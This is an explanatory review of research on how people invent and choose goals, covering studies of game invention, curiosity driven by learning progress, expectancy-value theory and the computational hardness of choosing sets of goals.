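Davidson and colleagues suggest that language models could help with coherence, since these models can write code and have broad knowledge of which things go together. The 2025 work on games has mostly used language models for other tasks, such as translating people's games into code, estimating which games people are likely to suggest, and judging how much fun a game would be.

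Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, studied 484 board games, each invented by a different person. Participants first rated noughts and crosses and ten other grid games without playing them. They then invented a game they thought would be fun. Many recombined rules they had just seen, but several came up with something new, such as a game won by the first player to make an L shape out of five pieces.

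Collins and colleagues propose that people invent a game in two stages. An idea comes to mind, partly because of the games they have seen, and they then imagine playing it to see whether it would be fun. The researchers used language models to translate the games into code and to estimate how likely each one was as a first idea. A simulated novice, who chooses moves without looking far ahead, then played the games. The researchers worked out a fun score *U* from how balanced each game was, how rewarding it was to think about and how long it lasted. The probability that someone submits game *g* is then

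P(g) ∝ P₀(g) · exp(θ·U(g))

where P₀(g) is the language model's estimate and θ is how much fun matters. If θ is 0, people submit whatever comes to mind. If θ is 2, and two games are equally likely to come to mind but have fun scores of 0.8 and 0.3, people are about 2.7 times as likely to submit the first.

The model described people's games better when it included the fun score. The games participants invented also tended to have higher fun scores than the examples they had seen, or other games sampled from the same language. The fun score differs from the judgement in the Goal Program Generator, which is based mostly on how a program is written. Playing a game through, even in simulation, could reveal that its best strategy is to leave the golf balls alone.

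Collins and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the evidence that people imagine playing the games is indirect. The researchers saw only the games people submitted, not the ones they thought of and rejected. People might also pick games because they sound fun, without imagining playing them, a possibility the researchers plan to test. If the language model's predictions of which games come to mind are wrong, the fun score might improve the fit only by compensating for those errors.

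Language models can also judge games directly, with mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared people's ratings of how much fun 121 games would be with ratings from several models. Models that answered immediately matched people poorly. Models that first reasoned in words did better, but how well they matched people varied unevenly from less to more advanced models, more so than when they judged the games' expected payoffs. Newer models may do better, but replacing human raters with a language model would be risky without first checking its ratings against people's.

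Neither study compares games invented by a language model with games invented by people, so there are no ratings of a language model's games to compare directly with those of the matched and unmatched games. Such a comparison would need care because a language model's training text contains the rules of a huge number of games, and a game that is new to the bedroom might already exist elsewhere. The generator's games are easier to check for novelty because it learned from only 98 games.

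It also matters whose ratings a judge predicts. For at least one of the 121 games, people's ratings formed two clusters, with some people expecting much more fun than others, so a model that predicted the average would be wrong about both groups. Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting the fitness function to individual preferences, which would require more than one game from each person.

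## How do people choose among the goals open to them?

According to expectancy-value theory, the view held by Festinger and Atkinson, people choose among goals by weighing an outcome's value against their chance of getting it. In the simplest version, they multiply the two. Suppose the child in the bedroom values landing a ball on the top shelf at 10 and landing one in the bin at 4, and expects to hit the shelf one time in ten and the bin six times in ten. The shelf is then worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the bin is worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the child should aim for the bin.

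This works well enough for goals with an obvious payoff, such as the salary that Molinaro and Collins mention as one reason to become a doctor. It works less well for play. By this calculation, hitting the bin is worth more as the child gets better at it, yet a child who never misses will probably get bored.

One solution is to make success worth more when it is less likely. If the chance of success is *p* and success is worth 1 − *p*, the product *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest when *p* is one half. The child then prefers a target that is neither too easy nor too hard, and moves on to a harder one as the throws improve. People do often prefer intermediate difficulty. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) cites examples that include curiosity about trivia questions and what infants look at. But someone who guesses coin tosses will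 always be right about half the time, so by this rule guessing them is an ideal goal. To see that it is a waste of time, a person has to notice that they are not getting any better.

### Following progress

Learning progress is close to zero both for goals that are too easy, because there is little left to improve, and for impossible goals, because practice doesn't help. Someone who prefers goals they are improving at will therefore avoid both, without having to know in advance which goals are too easy or impossible.

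Ten and colleagues tested whether people choose this way. They recruited 400 people online and analysed data from 382. On each trial, participants picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a monster from it, guessed which of two foods it liked and immediately learned whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined which food they liked. Monsters in the second family differed in two features, but only one determined their preference. In the third family, the preference depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, it was random, so participants could not learn to predict it.

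After 15 required guesses on each family, each person made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

The people who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their time on the random family, more than on any other. Those with no set goal spent the most time on the easiest family, at 33 per cent. Of these 186 people, 52 still mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

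To explain the choices, the researchers gave each family a score:

U = w₁ × C + w₂ × L

C is the proportion of correct guesses among a person's last 15 on that family. L is learning progress, measured as the change in that proportion between the earlier and later parts of the same 15 guesses. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person, and people are more likely to choose families with higher scores.

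Suppose someone guessed right on 9 of their last 15 tries with the third family, 3 in the first 7 and 6 in the last 8. With the random family, they guessed right on 8 of their last 15, 4 in each part. If they look only for difficulty, they will choose the random family, because their success rate there is lower (53 per cent against 60). If they look for progress, they will choose the third family, where their success rate rose from 43 to 75 per cent.

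The model with both terms predicted choices better than a model with either term alone. Ten and colleagues compared the models by AIC, which adds a penalty for each extra weight and is lower for better models. The two-term model averaged 492, while random choice would score 693. Excluding 17 people who had not mastered any family, the two-term model had the best score for 71 per cent of the people who expected a test and 74 per cent of the others.

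The researchers also identified people whose choices mainly followed difficulty and people whose choices mainly followed progress. After about 80 trials, the difficulty-seekers increasingly chose the random family, while the progress-seekers did not. By the end, 64 per cent of the progress-seekers had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of the difficulty-seekers. The theory predicts this, but people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow, so the comparison can't show that following progress made them learn more.

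These results do not show that most people seek progress. On the researchers' common scale, the average weight on progress was 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in each. Many people must have had weights near or below zero. Progress still helped predict the choices of people with negative weights, because they tended to move away from families on which they were improving. The progress signal is also noisy. For someone who is purely guessing, the change in success rate between seven guesses and the next eight has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, compared with the 32-point rise in the example above.

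Earlier studies of adults had found no sign that people choose activities based on how much progress they are making. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes one such study, in which people chose among 64 games and reported how much they had improved. Difficulty and novelty predicted which game people chose next, but reported improvement did not.

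People may be poor at reporting their own progress, so Poli and colleagues estimated it with a model that learned from the same events the players saw. In their game, 55 people guessed where one of three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. The characters differed in how scattered their hiding places were and how often they moved to a new area. Players could switch characters whenever they liked and got no reward for a correct guess. Learning progress, measured as the fall in the model's error from one trial to the next, predicted when people switched (p = 0.005). Novelty did not significantly predict switching (p = 0.09), though the researchers conclude that both guided exploration overall.

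They later reported a similar pattern among 102 four-year-olds in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024). The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. Since the researchers supplied the characters, the result doesn't show whether learning also explains the odd goals children set themselves, such as going round a spiral five times.

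These studies measure learning progress in different ways. Ten and colleagues compared two parts of the last 15 guesses, while Poli and colleagues compared the last two trials. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a formula Poli and colleagues promote may be suboptimal, and that the size of the change should count whether performance rises or falls. When a character moves to a new hiding area, guesses suddenly get worse. The usual formula counts this as negative progress, even though there is now more to learn. With absolute values, the same drop is a reason to stay. But lucky and unlucky streaks on a random task could then both look like progress. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that can distinguish these versions.

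### Progress that doesn't show

All these measures depend on a visible change in performance or error, but some goals provide none until the end. Someone trying every combination on a lock with 1,000 possibilities still has a success rate of zero after 600 failed attempts. But if they have kept track of the combinations they tried, they know that only 400 remain.

In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) use the term *latent learning progress* for progress that a person infers from knowledge of the task before performance changes. They tested whether it affects which goals people choose. The participants were 175 students at the University of California, Berkeley, not counting four whom the researchers excluded for writing down solutions. Each student played an alchemist who could try to make six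 potions, which served as the goals.

Every potion required either two or four ingredients from a set of four. A player could use each ingredient only once, and the order mattered. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for a four-ingredient one. Only one recipe worked for each potion. A flask filled if the player tried the right recipe and stayed empty otherwise.

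The students first made two compulsory attempts at each potion. In each of the 144 learning trials that followed, they chose a potion and tried a recipe. They earned no points or bonuses, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes. At the end, they had to make every potion several times without feedback.

The researchers modelled the choice of potion with a *softmax* rule, which turns the values of the options into probabilities. With two influences on value, the probability of choosing goal *g* is

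P(g) = exp(β₁·V₁(g) + β₂·V₂(g)) / Σ exp(β₁·V₁(h) + β₂·V₂(h))

where the sum runs over all the available goals *h*. V₁ is the person's estimate of how well they perform on a goal, V₂ is their estimate of latent learning progress, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights on each. After every attempt, the estimates for the chosen goal move part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate)

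The learning rate α sets how far they move. For performance, the latest result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For latent learning progress, it is

LLP = 1 − (different recipes tried / possible recipes)

until the student first makes the potion, and 0 from then on. Despite the name, this quantity is the proportion of recipes that remain untested, so it falls as the student makes progress. Someone who has tried six of the 12 recipes for a potion without success has an LLP of 0.5.

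Both influences had negative weights on average. The table shows three goals at different stages, using weights of −4 on performance and −3 on the untested proportion, which are close to the study's averages. For simplicity, it assumes that the person's estimates are accurate and that performance on an untouched goal counts as 0. The last three columns give the chance of choosing each goal with both weights and with each weight alone.

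| Goal | Performance | Untested proportion | Value with both weights | Both weights | Performance only | Untested proportion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 0 | −4 | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| Half searched | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 77% | 50% | 18% |
| Untouched | 0 | 1 | −3 | 17% | 50% | 4% |

(The percentages are rounded. The researchers' model starts performance at 1/6 and not at 0, which would reduce the untouched goal's share to about 10 per cent.)

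Together, the two negative weights favour a goal that the person has not yet achieved but is close to working out. A person with only the weight on performance would avoid the learned goal but have no preference between the other two, and so might abandon a search halfway. If the only weight were on the untested proportion, the person would mostly go back to the learned goal, because nothing remains to test there.

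Many students stayed with one potion, often trying recipes in a systematic order, and moved on once they had solved it. After solving all six, some began to alternate between them, as if to check that they still remembered the recipes.

Molinaro and colleagues compared five models. For each student, their method divides a total of 1 among the models according to how well each explains that student's choices. These are the averages:

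| Influences on the choice of goal | Average share |
|---|---|
| Performance and latent learning progress | 0.63 |
| Performance, latent learning progress and shared structure | 0.22 |
| Performance and ordinary learning progress | 0.12 |
| Performance and shared structure | 0.04 |
| Performance alone | 0.00 |

The 0.63 is the first model's average share of the explanation, so it doesn't mean that exactly 63 per cent of students fitted that model. When the researchers varied their assumptions, for example by requiring three successes before a recipe counted as learned, the first model's share ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the share for ordinary learning progress never rose above 0.19.

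"Shared structure" refers to a hidden shortcut in one of the two four-ingredient recipes, which consisted of two of the two-ingredient recipes in sequence. Students who learned both four-ingredient recipes took about 17 attempts on average to find the one with the shortcut and 22 to find the other, which suggests that some of them noticed the connection. They also chose the potion with the shortcut slightly less often, probably because they solved it sooner. The researchers had trouble telling the top two models apart in simulated data, so the split between them (0.63 and 0.22) is less certain than their combined lead.

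The task was well suited to finding an effect of latent progress. Success was rare at first, so students could learn little from ordinary progress. One correct answer was also enough to succeed, so there was no gradual improvement to follow. The results are good evidence that people can use latent progress in such conditions, but they don't show that it would matter more than visible progress to someone learning the violin. It's also unclear how to calculate latent progress for the violin, since nobody can list every way of playing a piece and eliminate the ones that failed. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is specific to the task and that a general definition is still missing.

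Persistence could also explain these choices, since Holton and colleagues review evidence that people become strongly attached to goals they have chosen. In the potion game, the unsolved goal with the fewest untested recipes is usually the one the student has tried most, so attachment would produce much the same choices. Molinaro and colleagues checked for this by adding a tendency to repeat earlier choices to every model, and the version with performance and latent progress still had the largest share, at 0.70. A more direct test would have new players choose between an untouched potion and one for which someone else had already ruled out half the recipes. Attachment could not explain a preference for the second potion.

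Students also differed a great deal. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their behaviour:

- The largest group, of 75, learned very well and made use of the shortcut.
- A group of 53 did moderately well but struggled with the four-ingredient potions, which they kept choosing.
- Another 39 switched often and frequently failed to learn or remember recipes. Both influences had less effect on their choices than on other students'.
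- The last eight mostly repeated a few potions that they could already make. They succeeded on 67 per cent of the learning trials, but on only 46 per cent of the test trials, when they could no longer choose.

How much weight people give to their performance seems to depend on the situation as well as the person. In the monster game, people who expected a test tended to choose families they did badly on, while those with no set aim tended to choose families they did well on. The alchemists had no set aim either, yet most avoided potions they had mastered, perhaps because they had nothing more to learn from a recipe they had solved. The two studies also recruited very different people, which could explain the difference.

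Effort may matter less for curiosity than for choice. Molinaro and Collins describe people weighing the downsides of a goal before they commit to it, but *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort has no effect on how curious people are. These claims are compatible because someone can be as curious about a hard question as about an easy one and still decide not to pursue the hard one.

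In both games, the researchers gave participants a fixed list of goals. Someone deciding what to do with a free afternoon has no such list, and can't choose a goal that never comes to mind, however much progress it would offer.

### If goals create value, what selects the goal?

Learning progress can explain a choice only if the person already values progress. Expectancy-value theory starts with outcomes that the person finds desirable. Both explanations are circular in the way that *Goals and the Structure of Experience* objects to, because what a person values depends on the goals they already have. In the desert island experiment, a wooden chair was more useful than a safe because the goal was to start a fire. The chair's usefulness depended on that goal, so people could not have used it to decide whether to start a fire.

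One answer is that value begins with the body's needs. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) start from what they call the reward paradox. Nature doesn't award points the way a video game does. An animal that eats an apple gets a taste and has to infer what that taste is worth.

They build on a theory in which each bodily need has a *setpoint*, the level the body works to maintain. An action's reward is how much closer it brings the animal to its setpoints overall. Suppose an animal is 2 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the setpoints is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47. One unit of water reduces the distance to √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.61, a reward of 0.87. One unit of food reduces it to √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12, a reward of 0.35. The animal should therefore drink. If the shortages were reversed, it should eat. Its needs determine the value of each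 option, so it doesn't have to choose a goal first.

This removes the circularity for food and water, but bodily needs rarely explain why people take up chess. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn *cognitive setpoints* for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and try to keep them all in balance.

*A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2019) gives this some support. Participants built up two assets over a series of trials, and their pay depended on whichever total was smaller. Their choices reflected both what was on offer and which asset they needed more, much as the animal's choice depends on whether it is hungrier or thirstier. However, the payment rule created the need for balance. The experiment shows that people can treat money-like assets as needs, but it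 leaves open the harder question of why someone adopts a new setpoint when nobody pays them to. If they adopt it because they value what it stands for, the explanation is circular again.

A second reply is that people use a higher-order criterion, a standard for judging goals that is separate from the goals themselves. In theories of *meta-reasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason, this standard typically balances how useful a goal is against how much thinking it requires. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* makes two objections. The theories don't explain why a person finds those things useful, or why they count only thinking against a goal, when goals also use energy and strain friendships. Anyone who justifies the standard by a further preference has to justify that preference too, and so on without end.

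The regress is a serious problem if people have to choose their standard for a reason, but they may not have to. For instance, evolution could have given people a taste for learning progress, as it gave them a taste for sugar. That would explain why people have this standard without requiring a further preference. This explanation would still need evidence, and the wide spread of weights in the monster game suggests that any such taste varies a lot between people.

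*Goals and the Structure of Experience* proposes judging a goal by its telic states, the groups into which it sorts experience. These should be fine enough to be informative but still reachable with the agent's abilities. In a chess opening, checkmate is too remote to guide the next move. Developing the pieces and controlling the centre is a better early goal because a player can see how to do it. The paper argues that some properties of telic states, such as being reachable, are desirable whatever the goal, so they need no further preference to justify them.

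This is an attractive way to match goals to ability, but it is still a higher-order criterion, as the proposal partly implies by requiring that something make one set of telic states more desirable than another. It also gives no reason to choose between two goals that are equally reachable and equally fine-grained, such as stacking blocks by colour and stacking them by size. In the chess example, controlling the centre is worthwhile because it helps to win, so the player is choosing a subgoal for an existing end rather than choosing an end.

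*Goals and the Structure of Experience* applies the same idea to choices that change what a person wants, such as becoming a parent. Someone who decides by their present goals may soon give those goals up, and they can't yet decide by the goals they will have afterwards. On the telic account, they could choose the new life for the way it would organise their experience. But they would need to know how a parent's experience is organised, and people who have been through such changes often report seeing the world in unexpected ways.

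Molinaro and Collins accept the circle as a loop in which today's goals shape tomorrow's. They add that current goals may also bias which new ones come to mind, so a person who has taken up climbing may start to think of other things to climb. This loop is not contradictory, since each step depends only on earlier ones, but it needs a starting point, which bodily needs or an inborn interest in learning could provide. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record their goals and values separately to see which tends to change first.

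## Why is choosing goals computationally hard?

In the potion game, students picked one goal at a time from a list of six. But people usually have several goals at once, so they have to choose a set. Six candidates can form 2⁶ = 64 different sets, counting the empty one. Each additional candidate doubles the number, so 20 candidates give more than a million sets and 30 give more than a billion.

Choosing goals becomes hard when they conflict, when they share means, or when time or money is limited. A large number of possible sets doesn't make the choice hard by itself. A child with 30 ideas for the summer holidays can combine them into about a billion different sets. But if there is time for all 30, and no idea makes another more or less worthwhile, the child can consider each idea once and adopt every one worth having. Those 30 decisions are certain to produce the best set.

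### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast the number of basic steps grows as the input gets longer. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as n or n², apart from a constant factor. Van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005), in *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, worked out what this means for someone choosing among n items, such as pizza toppings or committee members, who takes a tenth of a second over each step:

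| Items | n steps | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | 1.2 days |
| 30 | 3 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 3.4 years |
| 50 | 5 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 3.5 million years |

Looking at each of n items once takes n steps, and looking at every set of them takes 2ⁿ. Working faster hardly helps with looking at every set. In five minutes, this person could look at every set of 11 items. Someone who could do 1,000 steps at once could handle only 21 items in the same time. Computers have the same problem once there are somewhat more items. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a diner who can imagine a billion salads a second. This diner would need 13 days to compare every possible salad from a bar with 50 ingredients, and about 37 years with 60 ingredients.

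Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. It may be hard to tell whether any set of goals has a total value of at least 10, but adding up the value of a proposed set is easy. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every question in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This belief is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that can be answered quickly. The conjecture is unproven, so any claim that no quick method exists assumes that P ≠ NP.

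Researchers usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard with a *reduction*, which is a quick way to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. Anyone with a quick method for the new problem could then solve the known one quickly too.

### Goals that conflict

In 1996, Fishburn and LaValle studied a model in which a set's value is the sum of its items' values, plus or minus an adjustment for each pair. A pair of goals might be worth less together because each takes up the evenings that the other needs. Fishburn and LaValle outlined a proof that finding the best set is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that it stays NP-hard even if every goal is worth 1, some pairs conflict, and each conflict costs 1:

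total = number of goals adopted − number of conflicts among them

Their reduction starts from a problem called Independent Set, which asks whether a network contains at least *k* points with no links between them. Let each point be a goal and each link a conflict. The best total then equals the size of the largest conflict-free set, for two reasons:

1. A conflict-free set of *k* goals has a total of *k*. The best total is therefore at least the size of the largest conflict-free set.
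2. Take any set of goals, and call its total *p*. If two of its goals conflict, drop one of them. This loses 1 and removes at least one conflict, so the total does not fall. Repeat until there are no conflicts left. The remaining set still has a total of at least *p*, so it must contain at least *p* goals. The best total therefore can't be greater than the size of the largest conflict-free set.

A quick way to find the best total would therefore answer Independent Set quickly, which makes this choice of goals NP-hard as well.

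Suppose that five goals form a ring, so that A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. These are the best results for each number of goals:

| Goals adopted | Fewest possible conflicts | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The best total is 2, which A and C achieve. A, B and D also total 2, but A and B conflict, and dropping either one leaves a conflict-free pair with the same total. Every goal in the ring has the same value and the same number of conflicts, so the agent has to consider goals in combination rather than one at a time. In a large network with many interconnected conflicts, there may be no quick way to find the best combination.

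Goals can also help each other. Van Rooij and colleagues considered the reverse case, in which each item subtracts 1 from the total value and each helpful pair adds 1. The agent can solve this version easily by sorting the items into connected groups, keeping every group whose links form a loop, and dropping the rest. But the problem becomes NP-hard again if the agent must choose exactly *k* items. This requirement leaves fewer sets to consider, but the agent may have to find *k* items that all help one another.

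### Settling for less

Finding a set that is merely good enough is, in general, no easier than finding the best one. An agent who could quickly find out whether any set reached a given total could try higher and higher totals until no set did, and so find the best. Van Rooij and colleagues also showed that a low target doesn't remove the difficulty. To find five goals out of 100 that don't conflict with each other, an agent could check every group of five, but there are about 75 million. Each increase in the target multiplies the work, and there is strong theoretical evidence that no method avoids this for all networks.

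Starting with too many goals can be easier than starting with none. If someone has adopted every goal and would be satisfied with raising the total value by 8, van Rooij and colleagues' method takes a number of steps that grows like 2⁸ × n, where n is the number of goals and all goals are equally valuable. With 20 goals and a tenth of a second per step, 256 × 20 steps take about 8.5 minutes, while a method that needed 20⁸ steps would take 81 years. The method is fast because it only considers dropping goals whose conflicts subtract more from the total than the goals add. Each such drop raises the total by at least 1, so eight drops are enough. If the goals can differ in value without limit, a small target for improvement no longer guarantees a fast search.

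Another way to settle for less is to accept any choice of goals that is guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible total, whatever goals are on the list. But when the goals form a network of conflicts, probably no fast method can guarantee even half of the best total.

To see why, suppose an agent had a quick method that always found at least half the best total. On the ring of five, where the best is 2, it would guarantee only 1. Now replace each goal in the ring with a small ring of five goals. Wherever two of the original goals conflicted, every goal in one small ring conflicts with every goal in the other. The new network has 25 goals, and its largest conflict-free set has four, two from each of two small rings. The method guarantees half of that, so after dropping one goal from any remaining conflict, the agent has at least two goals that don't conflict. If both are in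 the same small ring, the goals at the same positions in the original ring don't conflict either. If they are in different small rings, the two goals that those rings replaced don't conflict. Either way, the agent has found the best answer to the original problem.

In larger networks, the same trick turns a guarantee of 50 per cent into one of about 71 per cent (the square root of a half). Repeating it gives 84 per cent, then 92 per cent. A quick method that guaranteed any fixed fraction could therefore be improved until it came as close to the best as anyone liked. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that this is impossible unless P = NP. Later work by Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that for large networks of n goals, no quick method can guarantee even a fraction of 1/n^0.99. Adopting one goal at random guarantees 1/n, which is hardly worse.

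### Limited time and shared means

Choosing among goals is hard when they compete for time, even if they don't otherwise affect one another. Suppose someone has 10 free hours. One goal takes 6 hours and is worth 7, and two others take 5 hours each and are worth 5 each. If the person starts with the goal that gives the most value per hour, the total is 7, because the remaining 4 hours are too few for either of the others. Choosing the other two goals instead gives a total of 10.

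This is the Knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but often manageable. If the times are in whole hours, a computer can fill in a table of the best total for each number of hours, adding one goal at a time. With 20 goals and 40 hours, the table has about 800 entries. The problem is hard only when the numbers are large or finely measured enough to make the table enormous. If every goal takes the same time, the person can just pick the most valuable ones that fit.

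A person can also save time by finding an activity that serves several goals. Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, represent this as a network with means on one side, goals on the other, and a link wherever a means can achieve a goal. In their main example, a visitor to London who wants to see the sights could book a central hotel, buy a travel ticket, hire a bicycle or take a river cruise, but doing all of these would cost too much. They study two problems:

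- *Maximum Coverage* asks which *k* means achieve the most goals.
- *Set Cover* asks for the smallest number of means that achieve all the goals.

Both are NP-hard even when, as Reichman and colleagues assume, all goals are equally valuable, all means cost the same, and any one linked means is enough to achieve a goal. Dropping these assumptions can't make the general problem easier, because the general problem still includes these simple cases.

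Here is a small example with six goals and three means:

| Means | 1. Get fit | 2. Meet people | 3. Get outdoors | 4. Learn about wildlife | 5. Practise photography | 6. Earn a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing club | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Online course in wildlife photography | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Gentle wildlife walks | | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

Suppose the person has time for two of these activities. A natural method, which computer scientists call *greedy*, is to pick whichever activity adds the most new goals at each step. The walks come first because they achieve four goals. Either of the others then adds only one, for a total of five. But the rowing club and the course together achieve all six. If the person instead wants to achieve all six goals with as few activities as possible, the greedy method picks all three activities, even though the rowing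 club and the course are enough.

The greedy method still has a useful guarantee for Maximum Coverage. Suppose the best choice of *k* means achieves *B* goals, and call the difference between *B* and what the greedy method has achieved so far the shortfall. The *k* means in the best choice could together make up the whole shortfall, so at least one of them could make up 1/*k* of it or more. The greedy method picks a means that adds at least as many goals, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the shortfall. After *k* picks, the shortfall is at most

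(1 − 1/k)^k · B < B/e

where e ≈ 2.718. The greedy method therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best result. With two picks the guarantee is better, at 75 per cent. In the example that means at least 4.5 goals, which has to be five, so the greedy method did exactly as badly as the guarantee allows. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no quick method can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e for every input, unless P = NP.

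The label "NP-hard" therefore covers choices that differ greatly in how well a quick method can do:

| Source of difficulty | Problem | Best guarantee from a quick method |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between goals | Independent Set | No fixed fraction of the best |
| Limited number of shared means | Maximum Coverage | About 63 per cent of the best |
| Limited total time | Knapsack | Any chosen fraction below 100 per cent |

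Maximum Coverage and Set Cover are problems of choosing means, since the wanted goals are given. In Maximum Coverage, the choice of means also determines which ends the person achieves. Someone who takes up the walks and the rowing club gives up the certificate, perhaps without having judged it less important than getting fit. The problem of conflicting goals is about choosing ends and doesn't involve means. In practice it's hard to separate the two choices, since goals often conflict only because of the means available. Practising the trumpet and letting a baby sleep conflict in a small flat, but not if there is a rehearsal room down the road.

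### Can the goal be reached at all?

So far, the agent has known which goals are achievable. In AI, finding out whether a goal is achievable is part of planning. A planning problem lists the facts that are true at the start, the facts that should be true at the end, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which it makes true or false. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is, in general, *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete questions are the hardest in the class. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that it also includes harder questions.

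One reason for the extra difficulty is that a simple goal may need a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, with a third peg to use along the way. The player moves one disc at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs. The puzzle isn't hard to solve, because there is a well-known method, but it shows why a proposed plan may be slow to check, unlike a set of goals whose values only need adding up.

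David Smith introduced *oversubscription planning* in 2004 for agents that can't achieve all their goals. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines it as a problem in which an agent has hard goals that it must achieve, optional soft goals, and a limit on the total cost of its actions. For example, a delivery firm might have to deliver medicines and then as many other parcels as its fuel allows. In a related problem, *net-benefit planning*, there is no fixed cost limit, and a plan's score is the value of the goals it achieves minus its cost. According to *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), researchers consider oversubscription planning the more challenging of the two.

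Choosing which goals to pursue is at least as hard as ordinary planning, because even with one optional goal, the agent must determine whether it can reach it. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* notes that net-benefit planning and finding the lowest-cost plan for a fixed set of goals are both PSPACE-complete. A finer analysis of whether each problem stays hard when one chosen quantity is small suggests that net-benefit planning is harder.

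However, *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) shows how to turn the choice of goals into an ordinary choice of actions in net-benefit planning. At the end of the plan, the agent must settle every optional goal by taking one of two extra actions. If it has achieved the goal, it can "collect" it without penalty. If it hasn't, it must "forgo" it and take a penalty equal to the goal's value. Forgoing a goal worth 5 is then better than spending 7 units of effort on it, so the plan with the lowest total of effort and penalties pursues the right goals. *Oversubscription Planning* (Aghighi and Jonsson, 2014) also translates problems with optional goals into the ordinary question of whether a plan exists.

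The translation can save a lot of computation. Without it, one planner in the experiments roughly had to find the best plan for every possible subset of the optional goals. The planner did far better on the translated problems, although a change in its search method also contributed.

A planning algorithm can choose between goals if it has a list of them and their values are in the same units as the costs of actions. This supports Molinaro and Collins's working assumption that choosing a goal is one more decision between options. But each goal needs a numerical value before planning starts, and people often don't have one.

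### Choosing what to think about

A person who can't consider every goal might consider only the promising ones. They must then decide where to spend their thinking time, and Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that this decision can be NP-hard too.

In one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a newspaper company has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much any number of hours of computing will save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, and save 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. One more hour changes the whole plan because work on the third city's routes saves money only after several hours. Conitzer and Sandholm proved by a reduction from Knapsack that dividing time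 in this way is NP-hard. The problem can be solved quickly if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before.

In another example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig. Not digging is worth 1, and an empty hole is worth 0.

| Option | Value if the metal is there | Chance that it is there | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
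| Copper | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. With 5 units of time, it should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold, in case there is something better. If there isn't, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average. Finding the best option to test first is NP-hard in general, even if the agent can test each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

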